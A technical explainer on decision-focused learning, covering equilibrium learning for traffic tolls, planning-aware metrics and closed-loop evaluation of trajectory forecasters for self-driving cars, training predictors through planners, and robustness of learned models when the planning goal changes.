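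Most games are not zero-sum. Drivers in traffic, for example, can all lose from congestion. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Learning and Intervention in Games*, extend the approach to such games. In their main example, the cost of a road or a public transport link includes travel time, money and a hidden cost such as discomfort. In equilibrium, every route that people use between two places costs the same, and no unused route is cheaper. If $x^*$ is the equilibrium traffic on each link and $c(x^*)$ the resulting costs, this means that

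$$c(x^*)^\top (x - x^*) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every feasible traffic pattern } x.$$

If costs stayed at their current values, no other pattern would have a lower total cost. Conditions of this form, called *variational inequalities*, describe the equilibria of many games with continuous choices.

Li and colleagues use the same differentiable solver in two modes. In learning mode, they adjust the hidden costs until the predicted traffic matches the observed traffic. In intervention mode, they keep the costs fixed and adjust a toll or the capacity of a road to improve the outcome for society. The intervention loss measures decision quality, but they use it to adjust only the toll or the capacity. They still fit the model of the travellers with a predictive loss, so using learning mode and then intervention mode is two-stage learning.

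They tried this on a simulated city where people could drive or take crowded public transport. The planner set tolls on driving to minimise total travel time, on the condition that the cost of crowding rose by no more than 15%. They compared tolls based on the true costs with tolls based on costs learned under four training settings:

| Costs used to set the tolls | Reduction in travel time | Increase in crowding cost |
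|---|---|---|
| True | 10.2% | 15.0% |
| Learned, setting a | 11.1% | 16.5% |
| Learned, setting b | 25.8% | 54.3% |
| Learned, setting c | 31.4% | 261.5% |
| Learned, setting d | 8.4% | 12.0% |

Settings b and c saved the most time only because they broke the limit on crowding, presumably because the learned costs made crowding look less serious than it was. Decision-focused learning would instead adjust the hidden costs according to how well the resulting tolls work. This would require estimating how travellers respond to tolls that nobody has charged, and the defender faced the same difficulty with untried patrols.

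### When there are several equilibria

The gradient is less reliable when a game has more than one equilibrium. In traffic, equilibrium may determine the total number of people on each road but not which groups of travellers take which routes. The matrix that implicit differentiation must invert is then singular. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by differentiating through the solver's steps, which gives the derivative of whichever equilibrium the solver reaches. This works when the equilibria form a connected set, as they do under the paper's assumptions about costs.

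Games with separate equilibria are a harder problem. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each can move to the left or the right. Passing safely is worth 1 on either side, a collision is worth 0, and the temperature is 0.25. This game has three quantal response equilibria. Each driver goes left 97.9% of the time in the first, goes right 97.9% of the time in the second, and chooses each side half the time in the third.

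Suppose also that local drivers go left, but the solver starts near the other equilibrium and predicts that they go right. Even if the learner already has the correct payoffs, the gradient of the average log-likelihood with respect to the value of passing on the right is about −4.5. Training therefore lowers this correct value, because the gradient describes only how the predicted equilibrium moves, not which equilibrium the drivers are in. Starting the solver from several points and keeping the equilibrium that best fits the records would help here, but larger games may have too many equilibria to search.

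## Which errors in predicting other road users matter to a self-driving car?

The errors that matter are those that lead the car to choose a worse plan, such as not braking for a pedestrian. The usual accuracy scores for predictions measure only how close the predicted path is to the real one, so they can't separate these errors from harmless ones. Researchers have proposed scores that take the car's plan into account, but there is little evidence so far that the prediction models that score best on them lead to better driving.

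In many self-driving systems, a perception module detects nearby road users, a forecaster predicts their movements over the next few seconds, and a planner chooses a path for the self-driving car, called the *ego vehicle*.

### One metre of error

If a road user is at position $x_t$ after $t$ steps and the forecast was $\hat{x}_t$, the *average displacement error* (ADE) and *final displacement error* (FDE) are

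$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{x}_T - x_T\rVert.$$

Many forecasters predict several possible paths with a probability for each. The scores *minADE* and *minFDE* measure the error of only the path closest to the real one, often out of six. *Relative Position Matters* (2025) also reports the *miss rate*, the share of cases in which even the closest endpoint is more than 2 metres off. Another common score is the negative log-likelihood of the real path under the forecast.

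None of these scores depends on where the ego vehicle is going. Suppose it is 2 metres wide and driving straight ahead. A pedestrian about to cross will be 0.5 metres left of the centre of its path when the vehicle arrives. Braking carries a penalty of 5 and a collision a penalty of 100. The table compares three forecasts that are each wrong by 1 metre at every step. The likelihood column assumes a circular bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre.

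| Forecast | ADE and FDE | Negative log-likelihood | Ego vehicle's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 20 m behind, predicted 21 m behind | 1 | 2.34 | keeps its speed | 0 |
| Pedestrian predicted 1.5 m left of centre | 1 | 2.34 | keeps its speed | 95 |
| Pedestrian predicted 0.5 m right of centre | 1 | 2.34 | brakes | 0 |

The direction of the error also matters, as in the security games, because only one of the two forecasts puts the pedestrian outside the ego vehicle's path.

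### Weighting errors by the planning cost

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, give more weight to errors about road users who affect the plan. They want a score that doesn't depend on any particular planner, so they start by learning a cost function from human driving:

$$c = \sum_i \theta_i\,\phi_i.$$

The features $\phi_i$ measure the distance from the lane centre, the heading relative to the lane, the distance to the goal, the control effort, how close the nearest road user is now, and how close one is forecast to come. *Continuous inverse optimal control* finds weights $\theta_i$ for which the human drivers' paths are locally optimal, meaning that no small change to a path would lower its cost.

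The next step is to calculate how much the cost changes when the predicted position of road user $a$ moves slightly. The size of this gradient, $g_a$, is the plan's *sensitivity* to that road user. Ivanovic and Pavone then use the sensitivities to weight an ordinary error score:

$$\text{PI-ADE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\left(1+\frac{g_a}{\sum_{a'}g_{a'}}\right)\text{ADE}_a.$$

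"PI" stands for "planning-informed", and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of road users. If the sensitivity is 0.9 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a car behind, their errors get weights of 1.9 and 1.1. This can reverse the ranking of two forecasters:

| Forecaster | Error for pedestrian | Error for car behind | ADE | PI-ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.75 | 1.23 |
| B | 0.5 m | 1.2 m | 0.85 | 1.14 |

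The weights lie between 1 and 2, so an error about one road user counts at most twice as much as an equal error about another. In the earlier example, one such error had a regret of 95 and the other had none.

The weighting can also miss the most dangerous errors, because the method calculates the sensitivity at the predicted position. If the forecast wrongly puts a pedestrian far from the car's path, the sensitivity is low and the error gets little extra weight. Ivanovic and Pavone's weight, $1+\max(0,\,g_{\text{predicted}}-g_{\text{true}})$, where $g$ is the sensitivity, has the same problem. In their simulated example, another vehicle approaches head-on. The sensitivity is 0.90 for a forecast that veers into the ego vehicle's path, 0.57 for the true path and 0.21 for a forecast that veers away. The formula gives the two forecasts weights of 1.33 and 1, although the paper reports a difference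 of only 25%. It penalises the false alarm but would give no extra weight to a missed hazard.

### What the nuScenes experiments found

Ivanovic and Pavone tested the method on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They learned the cost function from 128 scenes, or about 43 minutes of driving. Paths that minimised it matched human drivers' paths fairly well. The largest error in a scene averaged about 0.6 metres in one direction and 0.7 metres in the other.

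This does not show that the cost represents the effect of forecasts correctly. The learned weight is 11.9 on being close to someone now and 0.24 on being close to someone in the forecast. Leaving out the forecast term increased the errors in the reproduced paths by only about 4 centimetres. The data therefore provide little evidence of how forecasts should affect the plan, which is what the sensitivities are meant to measure. Ordinary driving also contains few near-collisions, so the cost may be least reliable in those situations, where mistakes are most serious.

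The experiments tested only one forecaster, Trajectron++, so they can't show whether the new score changes the ranking of forecasters. Trajectron++'s most likely forecasts were most accurate for the vehicles with the greatest influence on the plan. For pedestrians, its full probability forecasts were about equally good at low and high sensitivity and worse in between.

Ivanovic and Pavone also tested one object detector, Megvii, by requiring more accurate detections of road users to whom the plan was sensitive. Its score fell, which they interpret as evidence that its errors are likely to affect planning. However, a stricter requirement can never raise the score. They conclude that their metrics give a better estimate of driving performance, but they did not compare the scores with how well a car drove.

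### Comparing two plans

Another approach is to run a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, do this to evaluate object detectors. They train a neural network on about 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes to predict where a car will drive, given the map and the objects around it. Their score, *planning KL-divergence* (PKL), measures how much the detector's errors change that prediction:

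$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\big\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o)\big).$$

Here $o^*$ are the true objects, $o$ are the detected ones, and $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the ego vehicle's future position. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are the same. PKL penalises a detector more for missing vehicles that are close or fast, whereas the standard nuScenes score hardly changes with a missed vehicle's distance or speed.

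Philion and colleagues asked online workers which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous, using 75 scenes in which PKL and the standard score disagreed. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This supports PKL as a measure of apparent danger, but the errors were artificial and some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task.

A large change in the plan is not always costly, as Li and Yang (2023) point out in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*. A car may make a long but safe detour around an object that isn't there, or swerve only slightly and hit a real one. Their alternative, TIP, measures how much an error changes the planner's preference for the action that is really best. If $U(a)$ is the utility of action $a$ and $a^*$ is the best action given the true objects, the score is

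$$\min_a\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{detected}}\big[U(a^*)-U(a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}\big[U(a^*)-U(a)\big]\Big\}.$$

TIP includes the actions' costs, but it still differs from regret. Suppose the planner can brake or continue, with the same costs as before. For PKL, suppose also that the planner brakes with probability 0.9 when it detects a pedestrian and 0.1 when it doesn't.

| Detection error | PKL | TIP | Regret |
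|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a real pedestrian | 1.76 | −100 | 95 |
| Detects a pedestrian who isn't there | 1.76 | −100 | 5 |
| Misses a car behind that affects neither action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores identify the irrelevant error, but neither distinguishes a likely collision from needless braking. (PKL is higher for worse errors, while TIP is more negative.)

Li and Yang, who work at the self-driving company QCraft, asked ten drivers to compare pairs of scenes that TIP and PKL ranked differently. The drivers agreed with TIP's ranking 61% of the time. In another test, a car travelling at 14 m/s needed about 30 metres to stop. TIP rated a missed obstacle at 30 metres as worse than one at 20 metres, because the car would hit the nearer one even if it braked. This is reasonable only if all collisions are equally bad, since steady braking would slow the car from 14 to about 8 m/s before it hit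 the nearer obstacle.

### Do scores on recordings predict driving?

These scores are usually *open-loop*, meaning they compare predictions with a recording, so the predictions don't affect what happens next. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner uses the predictions to drive, on a road or in a simulator.

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared eight forecasters in both ways. The study paired each forecaster with two planners in turn, the simple RVO and the more sophisticated DESPOT, and ran 50 simulated drives per pair. It measured driving performance by safety, speed and comfort.

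The paper reports only changes in the correlation between prediction error and driving performance. The correlations in the table are reconstructed from these changes, assuming the paper measures them relative to a perfect correlation of −1. A useful error score should have a strongly negative correlation with driving performance, because larger errors should mean worse driving.

| Prediction error | RVO | DESPOT |
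|---|---|---|
| ADE on recorded data | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| ADE, only for road users who may affect the plan | −0.17 | +0.45 |
| minADE on recorded data | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| ADE while the planner is driving | −0.77 | −0.51 |

Measuring prediction error only for relevant road users helped a little, but measuring it during the drive helped much more. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the *dynamics gap*: a forecast changes what the self-driving car does, other road users react, and the forecaster then has to predict situations that the recording doesn't contain. Weighting the errors on a recording by their importance can't correct for this.

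With eight forecasters, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Only the correlation of −0.77 does, so the result for DESPOT is suggestive at best.

The forecaster's speed also mattered. When DESPOT had to plan in real time, a constant-velocity forecaster that ran in 0.001 seconds had a driving score of 0.753, while HiVT, a neural network that took 0.024 seconds, scored 0.616. When DESPOT had 30 times as long to plan, the gap almost disappeared, at 0.761 compared with 0.753.

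### Closed-loop results from 2025 and 2026

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested forecasters in 50 scenes from the nuPlan driving dataset where the self-driving car had to interact with another road user. Of the two planners, MPCC considers only the most likely path of each road user, while RBMPCC prepares for several. The driving score runs from 0 to 1. The "mini" forecasters are smaller versions of the same networks.

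| Forecaster | minADE during the drive (m) | Score with MPCC | Score with RBMPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True future paths | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.94 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 1.07 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.18 | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| Simple physics | 1.52–2.93 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

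Wayformer was the most accurate forecaster but did not have the highest driving score with either planner. MTR-Mini had the highest driving score with RBMPCC, despite having 86% fewer parameters than MTR. Accuracy still seems to matter, because across the six neural networks the correlation between forecasting error and driving score is about −0.80 with MPCC and −0.68 with RBMPCC. Accuracy is a poor predictor of driving score mainly when the forecasters are similarly accurate.

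The ranking of forecasters also depended on the planner. The simple physics forecaster tied for the best score among real forecasters when used with MPCC but came last with RBMPCC, so no single ranking can be right for both planners. Ivanovic and Pavone object to planner-specific scores because the planner may have caused a poor result, and because other teams use different planners. That is a good reason for a public benchmark to avoid such scores, but a company choosing a forecaster for its own car needs to know how well it works with that car's planner. Li and Yang accept that scores depend on the planner and recommend comparing them only when they come from the same well-tested planner.

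*Measuring What Matters* (2025) also found that prediction error scores do not reflect planner performance. It proposes a score that combines accuracy with the diversity of the predicted paths, with weights that depend on the traffic situation, and reports that this score correlates more strongly with driving outcomes.

Two 2026 papers found a similar mismatch in scores for the self-driving car's own planned path, which is a different task from forecasting other road users. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, plans from drives that ended in a collision were closer to the human driver's path (a median of 1.2 metres away) than plans from completed drives (2.0 metres).

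*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for several driving systems. For seven systems, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop driving score, although the figures in their table give −0.14. Neither correlation is statistically significant. For eight systems, the rank correlation was 0.90 between the closed-loop score and an open-loop score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. An open-loop score can therefore be informative if it measures the consequences of a plan, but the sample is small and the systems differ in many other ways.

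### Rare dangers in a large average

Even a score with sensible weights can hide dangerous errors if it averages them with thousands of harmless ones. *PLOP* (2020) gives the example of a predicted path for the ego vehicle that ignores traffic lights. On recorded data, this path would score worse only in the few frames where the car should be preparing to brake.

Suppose a test has 10,000 forecasts, ten of which concern a pedestrian about to step into the road. Forecaster A is off by 3 metres in those ten cases and 0.50 metres in the rest. Forecaster B is off by 0.50 metres in the ten cases and 0.51 metres in the rest. A has the lower average error, at 0.503 metres compared with 0.510. A's average is still lower if the dangerous cases count double, which is the most that Ivanovic and Pavone's formula allows. B has the lower average only if each dangerous case counts at least four times as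 much as an ordinary one.

Reporting dangerous cases separately avoids this problem, but only works if there are enough of them. In Bouzidi and colleagues' test, the collision rate with RBMPCC was 8% for MTR and 2% for MTR-Mini, a difference of three collisions in 50 scenes.

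## Should the predictor be trained through the car's planner?

Training a predictor with information from the planner has improved the car's plans in simulation and on recorded traffic. But training on the plan alone can produce poor forecasts, so an ordinary prediction loss is still useful.

A planning-informed score can help an engineer choose between trained forecasters. To improve a forecaster, training must use the forecast's effect on the plan to update the network's weights. It can do this by penalizing prediction errors more when they affect the car, or by differentiating the plan with respect to the forecast.

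### Weighting errors by their effect on the controls

McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, keep the usual likelihood loss but give each road user a different weight:

$$\max_\theta \sum_n w_n \log q_\theta(y_n \mid x), \qquad w_n = \max_k \lVert \pi(y) - \pi(\hat{y}_n^k,\, y_{-n}) \rVert_1.$$

Here $x$ is the recorded past, $y_n$ is the recorded future of road user $n$, and $\pi$ is the planner, which turns everyone's futures into controls such as braking. The method draws ten possible futures $\hat{y}_n^k$ from the forecaster and substitutes each for $y_n$, leaving the other road users' futures $y_{-n}$ unchanged. The weight is the largest resulting change in the controls.

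A missed pedestrian gets a large weight, because the car would brake if it planned with the true path but doesn't when it plans with the forecast. Ivanovic and Pavone's gradient can be small in that case. But the weight doesn't reflect how harmful each mistake is, so braking when no one is there can count as much as failing to brake for a pedestrian.

The planner can contain any rules an engineer wants, because the method never differentiates it. The planner affects only the size of each weight, so the loss still falls when the forecaster gives a higher probability to what really happened.

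McAllister and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car had to drive 200 metres beside pavements from which pedestrians sometimes crossed. It used three-second forecasts to set its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following or stopping behind an obstacle. The researchers trained the forecasters on recorded expert drives, and pedestrians crossed more often in the test than in training. The table shows results from 100 drives per forecaster. Control error is the difference between the controls chosen with the forecast and those chosen with the true future.

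| Training | Successful drives | Collisions | ADE (m) | Control error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 89% | 11 | 2.09 | 0.59 |
| Likelihood, weighted by the planner's gradient | 94% | 4 | 1.98 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood, weighted by the largest change in controls | 99% | 1 | 2.14 | 0.55 |
| Control error alone | 85% | 14 | 3.48 | 0.63 |
| None (true distribution of pedestrian paths) | 98% | 2 | 1.58 | 0.51 |

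The improvement from 89% to 99% is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.005 if the drives are independent). The difference between 94% and 99% could be chance (p is about 0.12). Weighting by the average change in controls instead of the largest gave 93%. Another version took its weights from a network that learned which pedestrians helped to predict the car's path. This raised the success rate of that network's forecasts only from 89% to 91%.

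Training on control error alone led to a higher control error than training on likelihood. One possible reason is that most pedestrians never affect the car, so control error provides little information about how they move.

### Passing gradients through the planner

In *DiffStack*, Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues (2022) differentiate the plan itself. Their forecaster, Trajectron++, predicts up to 25 possible futures with a probability for each. The planner generates candidate paths along nearby lanes and picks the one with the lowest cost, and a controller then refines that path. The cost is a weighted sum much like Ivanovic and Pavone's, with terms for closeness to other vehicles, progress to the goal, lane keeping and control effort.

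To obtain a gradient, they soften the planner's choice, as on the ten-step road, and apply implicit differentiation to the controller. The training loss is

$$L = \alpha_1 L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha_2 L_{\text{plan}} + \alpha_3 L_{\text{ctr}}.$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ is Trajectron++'s usual prediction loss. $L_{\text{plan}}$ is low when the softened planner gives a high probability to the best candidate. $L_{\text{ctr}}$ scores the final path. In the main experiments, this score is the path's *hindsight cost*, which is the planner's cost function computed with the other vehicles' recorded futures. The weights were 1, 100 and 1,000, which made the three gradients similar in size.

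The data came from nuScenes. The system used four seconds of observed movement to plan the next three seconds. It forecast only one nearby vehicle and used the recorded futures of the others. The table shows how much each forecaster reduced the hindsight cost compared with ignoring that vehicle. The values are multiplied by 100 and averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Reduction in hindsight cost | ADE (m) | Negative log-likelihood |
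|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 1.61 | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Prediction loss, weighted by Ivanovic and Pavone's gradient | 1.77 | 1.43 | −1.06 |
| Planning and control losses | 1.87 | 1.37 | 8.01 |
| All three losses | 1.86 | 1.27 | 0.38 |
| None (recorded future) | 2.25 | – | – |

Training with all three losses closed 39% of the gap between ordinary training and perfect forecasts, without reducing accuracy. It beat the gradient-weighted loss by only about one standard error in hindsight cost, but more clearly in the planning loss.

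Karkus and colleagues also let the car drive for ten seconds while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. These costs are again relative to a planner that ignores the forecast vehicle, so lower is better:

| Cost (×100) | Prediction loss | All three losses |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to others | −8.21 | −8.20 |
| Lane keeping | 8.91 | 4.84 |
| Control effort | 0.18 | −0.99 |
| Total | 0.87 | −4.37 |

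The improvement came entirely from smoother driving and better lane keeping. With ordinary forecasts, the car often swerved to avoid movements that were unlikely to happen. The results don't suggest that training the predictor through the planner would reduce collisions.

DiffStack may understate some dangers because its collision term averages the squared distance over all possible futures before calculating the cost. If another vehicle has a 10% chance of being where the car is going and a 90% chance of being 10 metres away, the planner treats it as 9.5 metres away. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action*, instead give the planner each sampled future separately and limit the average risk in the worst of them. They also train the forecaster and planner together, and report safer and more comfortable driving than their baselines on two large datasets.

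### Where the decision loss comes from

A driving log contains one path for the car and the other road users' responses to that path. If a planner brakes where the human driver didn't, we can't tell from the log whether the car behind would have stopped. Training therefore needs a substitute for the true value of a plan.

One substitute is the distance from the human driver's path. DiffStack's imitation version uses the squared distance, but in ordinary driving this measure gives little information about which forecasts matter. Compared with ignoring the forecast vehicle, even perfect forecasts reduced the squared distance by only 0.028 square metres. Training with all three losses reduced it by 0.018, while ordinary forecasts increased it by 0.006. In a separate experiment, adjusting the weights in the planner's cost function reduced the squared distance from 0.38 to 0.32 square metres.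 Karkus and colleagues suggest that close interactions are rare in the data and that their cost function is too simple to describe human driving.

*DTPP* (2023) predicts how other road users would respond to each of several plans, but its prediction loss trains only the forecast for the plan closest to what the human driver did, because the log contains no responses to the others. *DTPP* adds a planning loss, with a weight of 0.1, that trains the model to rank the most human-like plan highest.

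A hand-made cost can score plans that differ from the human's. In the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark, the score is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \cdot \text{DAC} \cdot \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, DAC whether it stays in the drivable area, EP its progress, TTC its time to a possible collision, and C its comfort. *S2Planner* (2026) explains that the benchmark tests a four-second plan while other road users follow their recorded paths. A plan can therefore get a good score by relying on a gap that would have closed if the other drivers had reacted.

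Some systems also train on this score. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses it to construct training rewards, so its benchmark result partly measures how well it has learned the benchmark's formula. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains a system on scored alternatives to the human path. That system scored 95.14 out of 100 on NAVSIM but completed an average of 55.2% of each route in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator.

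Newer benchmarks score more of the possible manoeuvres. NAVSIM's second version adds prepared follow-up scenes that start from different positions. *Adaptive-WAM* (2026) explains that the scenes starting near where the car's plan ends count most. Waymo's end-to-end benchmark compares a plan with three paths rated by people, according to *SimWAM* (2026).

A simulator can test any manoeuvre, but the result depends on how the simulated road users react. McAllister and colleagues describe a simulated pedestrian's chance of crossing as depending on the pedestrian's direction and distance from the road, and don't mention the approaching car. A real pedestrian might wait for a fast car and walk in front of a slow one. The nuPlan simulator can replay recorded traffic or simulate drivers that react by a simple formula. Bouzidi and colleagues used recorded traffic so that every forecaster would face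 the same behaviour, which made the comparison fairer but less realistic.

### Forecasting whatever makes the planner copy the log

If training only rewards plans that resemble the human's path, the forecaster may learn to compensate for things missing from the planner. Suppose a driver slows down for a speed bump that isn't on the planner's map and covers 24 metres instead of 30 in three seconds. A pedestrian on the pavement has a 1% chance of stepping out. The planner slows the car in proportion to the predicted chance $P$ of this happening, so the car covers $30 - 12P$ metres in the same time.

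The imitation loss is $(6 - 12P)^2$, which is lowest at $P = 0.5$. The forecaster therefore learns to predict that the pedestrian will step out half the time, because this is the only way it can slow the car. Adding the expected negative log-likelihood, with a weight of 1, limits the error:

| Weight on the imitation loss | Predicted chance of stepping out | Distance covered (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 29.9 |
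| 0.001 | 0.012 | 29.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 28.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 24.7 |
| Imitation loss alone | 0.50 | 24.0 |

The opposite error is more dangerous. If a driver makes eye contact with a pedestrian and passes close by without slowing, the imitation loss is lower for a forecast that puts the pedestrian further away than they really were.

When DiffStack was trained without the prediction loss, the negative log-likelihood rose from 0.38 to 8.01, although the most likely forecasts were nearly as accurate. The collision term ignores the spread around each predicted path, so the planning and control losses did not keep that spread realistic. Restoring the prediction loss fixed this without making the plans noticeably worse. But the prediction loss did not fully protect accuracy when Karkus and colleagues made the other two losses five times as large. The average displacement error rose from 1.27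 to 1.64 metres, while the reduction in hindsight cost grew only from 1.86 to 1.89.

Correcting for another component's mistakes can also be useful. In one experiment, the researchers shifted all the forecaster's training targets by one metre. Ordinary training then led to worse plans than ignoring the other vehicle. Adding the planning and control losses reduced the average displacement error from 3.64 to 2.01 metres and made the plans about as good as those from ordinary training on correct targets. But a forecaster could learn false predictions in the same way to make up for a mistake in the planner's cost function.

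McAllister and colleagues' weighting carries less of this risk because its targets are always the recorded movements, but for the same reason it couldn't have corrected recorded movements that had been shifted.

### Do current systems need an explicit forecast?

Many research systems from 2025 and 2026 train perception, prediction and planning together as a single network, but this doesn't guarantee that the plan depends on the forecast. *MAP* (2025) removed certain modules from an existing system and found that the system's planning hardly changed. The paper suggests that the system may have made poor use of those modules' outputs.

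The usual open-loop scores on nuScenes are unlikely to show whether forecasts help. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites an earlier finding that these scores barely change when a system receives no perception input, because the car's own motion largely determines them.

Some successful systems no longer produce forecasts while driving. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues kept object detection as an additional training task but dropped others used in earlier systems. In initial closed-loop tests, those tasks had slowed the system down with no clear benefit. Their planner succeeded on 72.7% of the routes in Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short closed-loop tests in CARLA. In *ReDrive* (2026), Zhu, Chen and colleagues train a network to predict future visual features, but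 it can drive without making these predictions.

Other systems still benefit from modelling the future explicitly. *AlignDrive* (2026) uses forecasts to penalise plans that would lead to a collision. *ProDrive* (2026) reports that removing its model of the future made the car less safe and reduced its progress. Its ablations also support passing a training signal from that model to the planner. In DiffStack, the signal passes the other way, from the planner to the forecaster.

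Joint training can also make one task interfere with another. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that simply merging forecasting and planning reduced performance. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) reduces this interference by training different parameters for different tasks, and reports that this improved an existing driving system's open-loop and closed-loop results.

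The main argument for keeping an explicit forecast is that engineers can inspect it. If a car brakes unnecessarily, they can check whether the predictor forecast a hazard or the planner responded too strongly to a harmless forecast. This is useful only if the forecast is realistic and the planner uses it. DiffStack's forecasts are unrealistic when it is trained without a prediction loss, and the planner in the system tested in *MAP* may not have used its forecasts.

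Current benchmarks do little to show whether the benefit is worth the extra computation. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) points out that they tend to test forecasts in isolation or score the whole drive without evaluating the forecasts separately. Evidence from physical vehicles is also limited. *MIND-Stack* (2025) trained an earlier part of the system with a control loss and ran it on a real vehicle platform, but that part estimated the vehicle's own position, not the movements of other road users.

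## What happens to the learned model when the goal changes?

Decision-focused training corrects only the errors that lead to a worse plan under the training goal. If the goal changes, an error that was harmless can make the plan worse, and the training loss does not show this risk.

On the ten-step road, the true chance of completing a step is 0.93 and the road is worth 0.484. When the alternative is a sure payment of 0.40, every prediction above 0.912 has zero regret, so decision-focused training may produce a model that predicts 0.96. If the payment then rises to 0.60, the road's predicted value is still 0.665, so the traveller takes the road and loses 0.116. With an accurate model, the traveller would switch to the payment.

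Adding a little prediction loss doesn't necessarily prevent this. At a weight of 0.1, it kept the softened planner's prediction at about 0.958, which is still above the 0.950 that the prediction must fall below for a traveller choosing between the road and 0.60.

### Many models for one plan

The problem is general because many transition models can lead to equally good plans under a given reward function. These models all have the same decision loss, so training does not favour one that would also work for another goal. Decision-focused models are therefore *non-identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data and perfect optimisation would not single out one model.

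Work on value equivalence treats this freedom as an advantage because it gives a simple model more ways to succeed. Sharma and colleagues point out that it becomes a problem when someone reuses the model to plan for a different reward function. In one of their tests, two decision-focused models both earned 51 under the training reward. After the reward changed, one earned about 15 and the other about 40.

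In the test, an agent moves across a plane, one axis at a time. Each step covers 1.5 units along the first axis or 5 along the second, but the model must use the same length for both. The training reward depends only on the first axis. The new rewards also give some weight to the second, where the reward grows with distance until it drops sharply at 13.

Decision-focused training produces a step length of 1.5, which is correct for the only axis that matters in training. After two steps along the second axis, the agent is at 10. The model predicts that a third step would end at 11.5, but it would end at 15, beyond the cliff. Any step length above 3 would have predicted the fall. Maximum likelihood gives 3.25, which is wrong for both axes but long enough to keep the agent from stepping off the cliff.

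### Training for a range of goals

Sharma and colleagues' remedy is *robust decision-focused learning*, which trains one model to produce good plans for a range of reward functions. Each reward function is a weighted sum of known *basis rewards*, such as the shrinkage of a tumour and the side effects of a drug:

$$R_w(s,a) = \sum_k w_k R_k(s,a), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Let $\bar w$ be the weights used in training, $P(w)$ a distribution over the weights that may be needed later, and $\pi_{\theta,w}$ the policy that is optimal for $R_w$ in the model with parameters $\theta$. Writing $V_w$ for the true value of a policy under $R_w$, the objective is

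$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P(w)}\big[V_w(\pi_{\theta,w})\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{\bar w}(\pi_{\theta,\bar w}) \ge \delta.$$

The constraint keeps the plan good for the training goal, and the average chooses among the models that remain. (One version of the paper has "arg min" here, which is correct only when the quantity being averaged is an error instead of a value.)

In the road example, averaging removes the ambiguity. The last column gives the regret averaged over all payments between 0.40 and 0.60, with each payment equally likely.

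| Predicted chance per step | Predicted value of the road | Regret, payment 0.40 | Regret, payment 0.60 | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.349 | 0.084 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 0.92 | 0.434 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 0.93 | 0.484 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.94 | 0.539 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 0.96 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.034 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.034 |

Only the true probability has zero average regret. When the predicted value $\hat V$ is between 0.40 and 0.60, the average regret is $(\hat V - 0.484)^2/0.4$, which is a squared prediction error. Training for a range of goals restores the need for accuracy, but only about the value of the road and only within the range of payments the learner expects. Beyond that range the loss is flat again, so 0.96 and 0.99 have the same loss.

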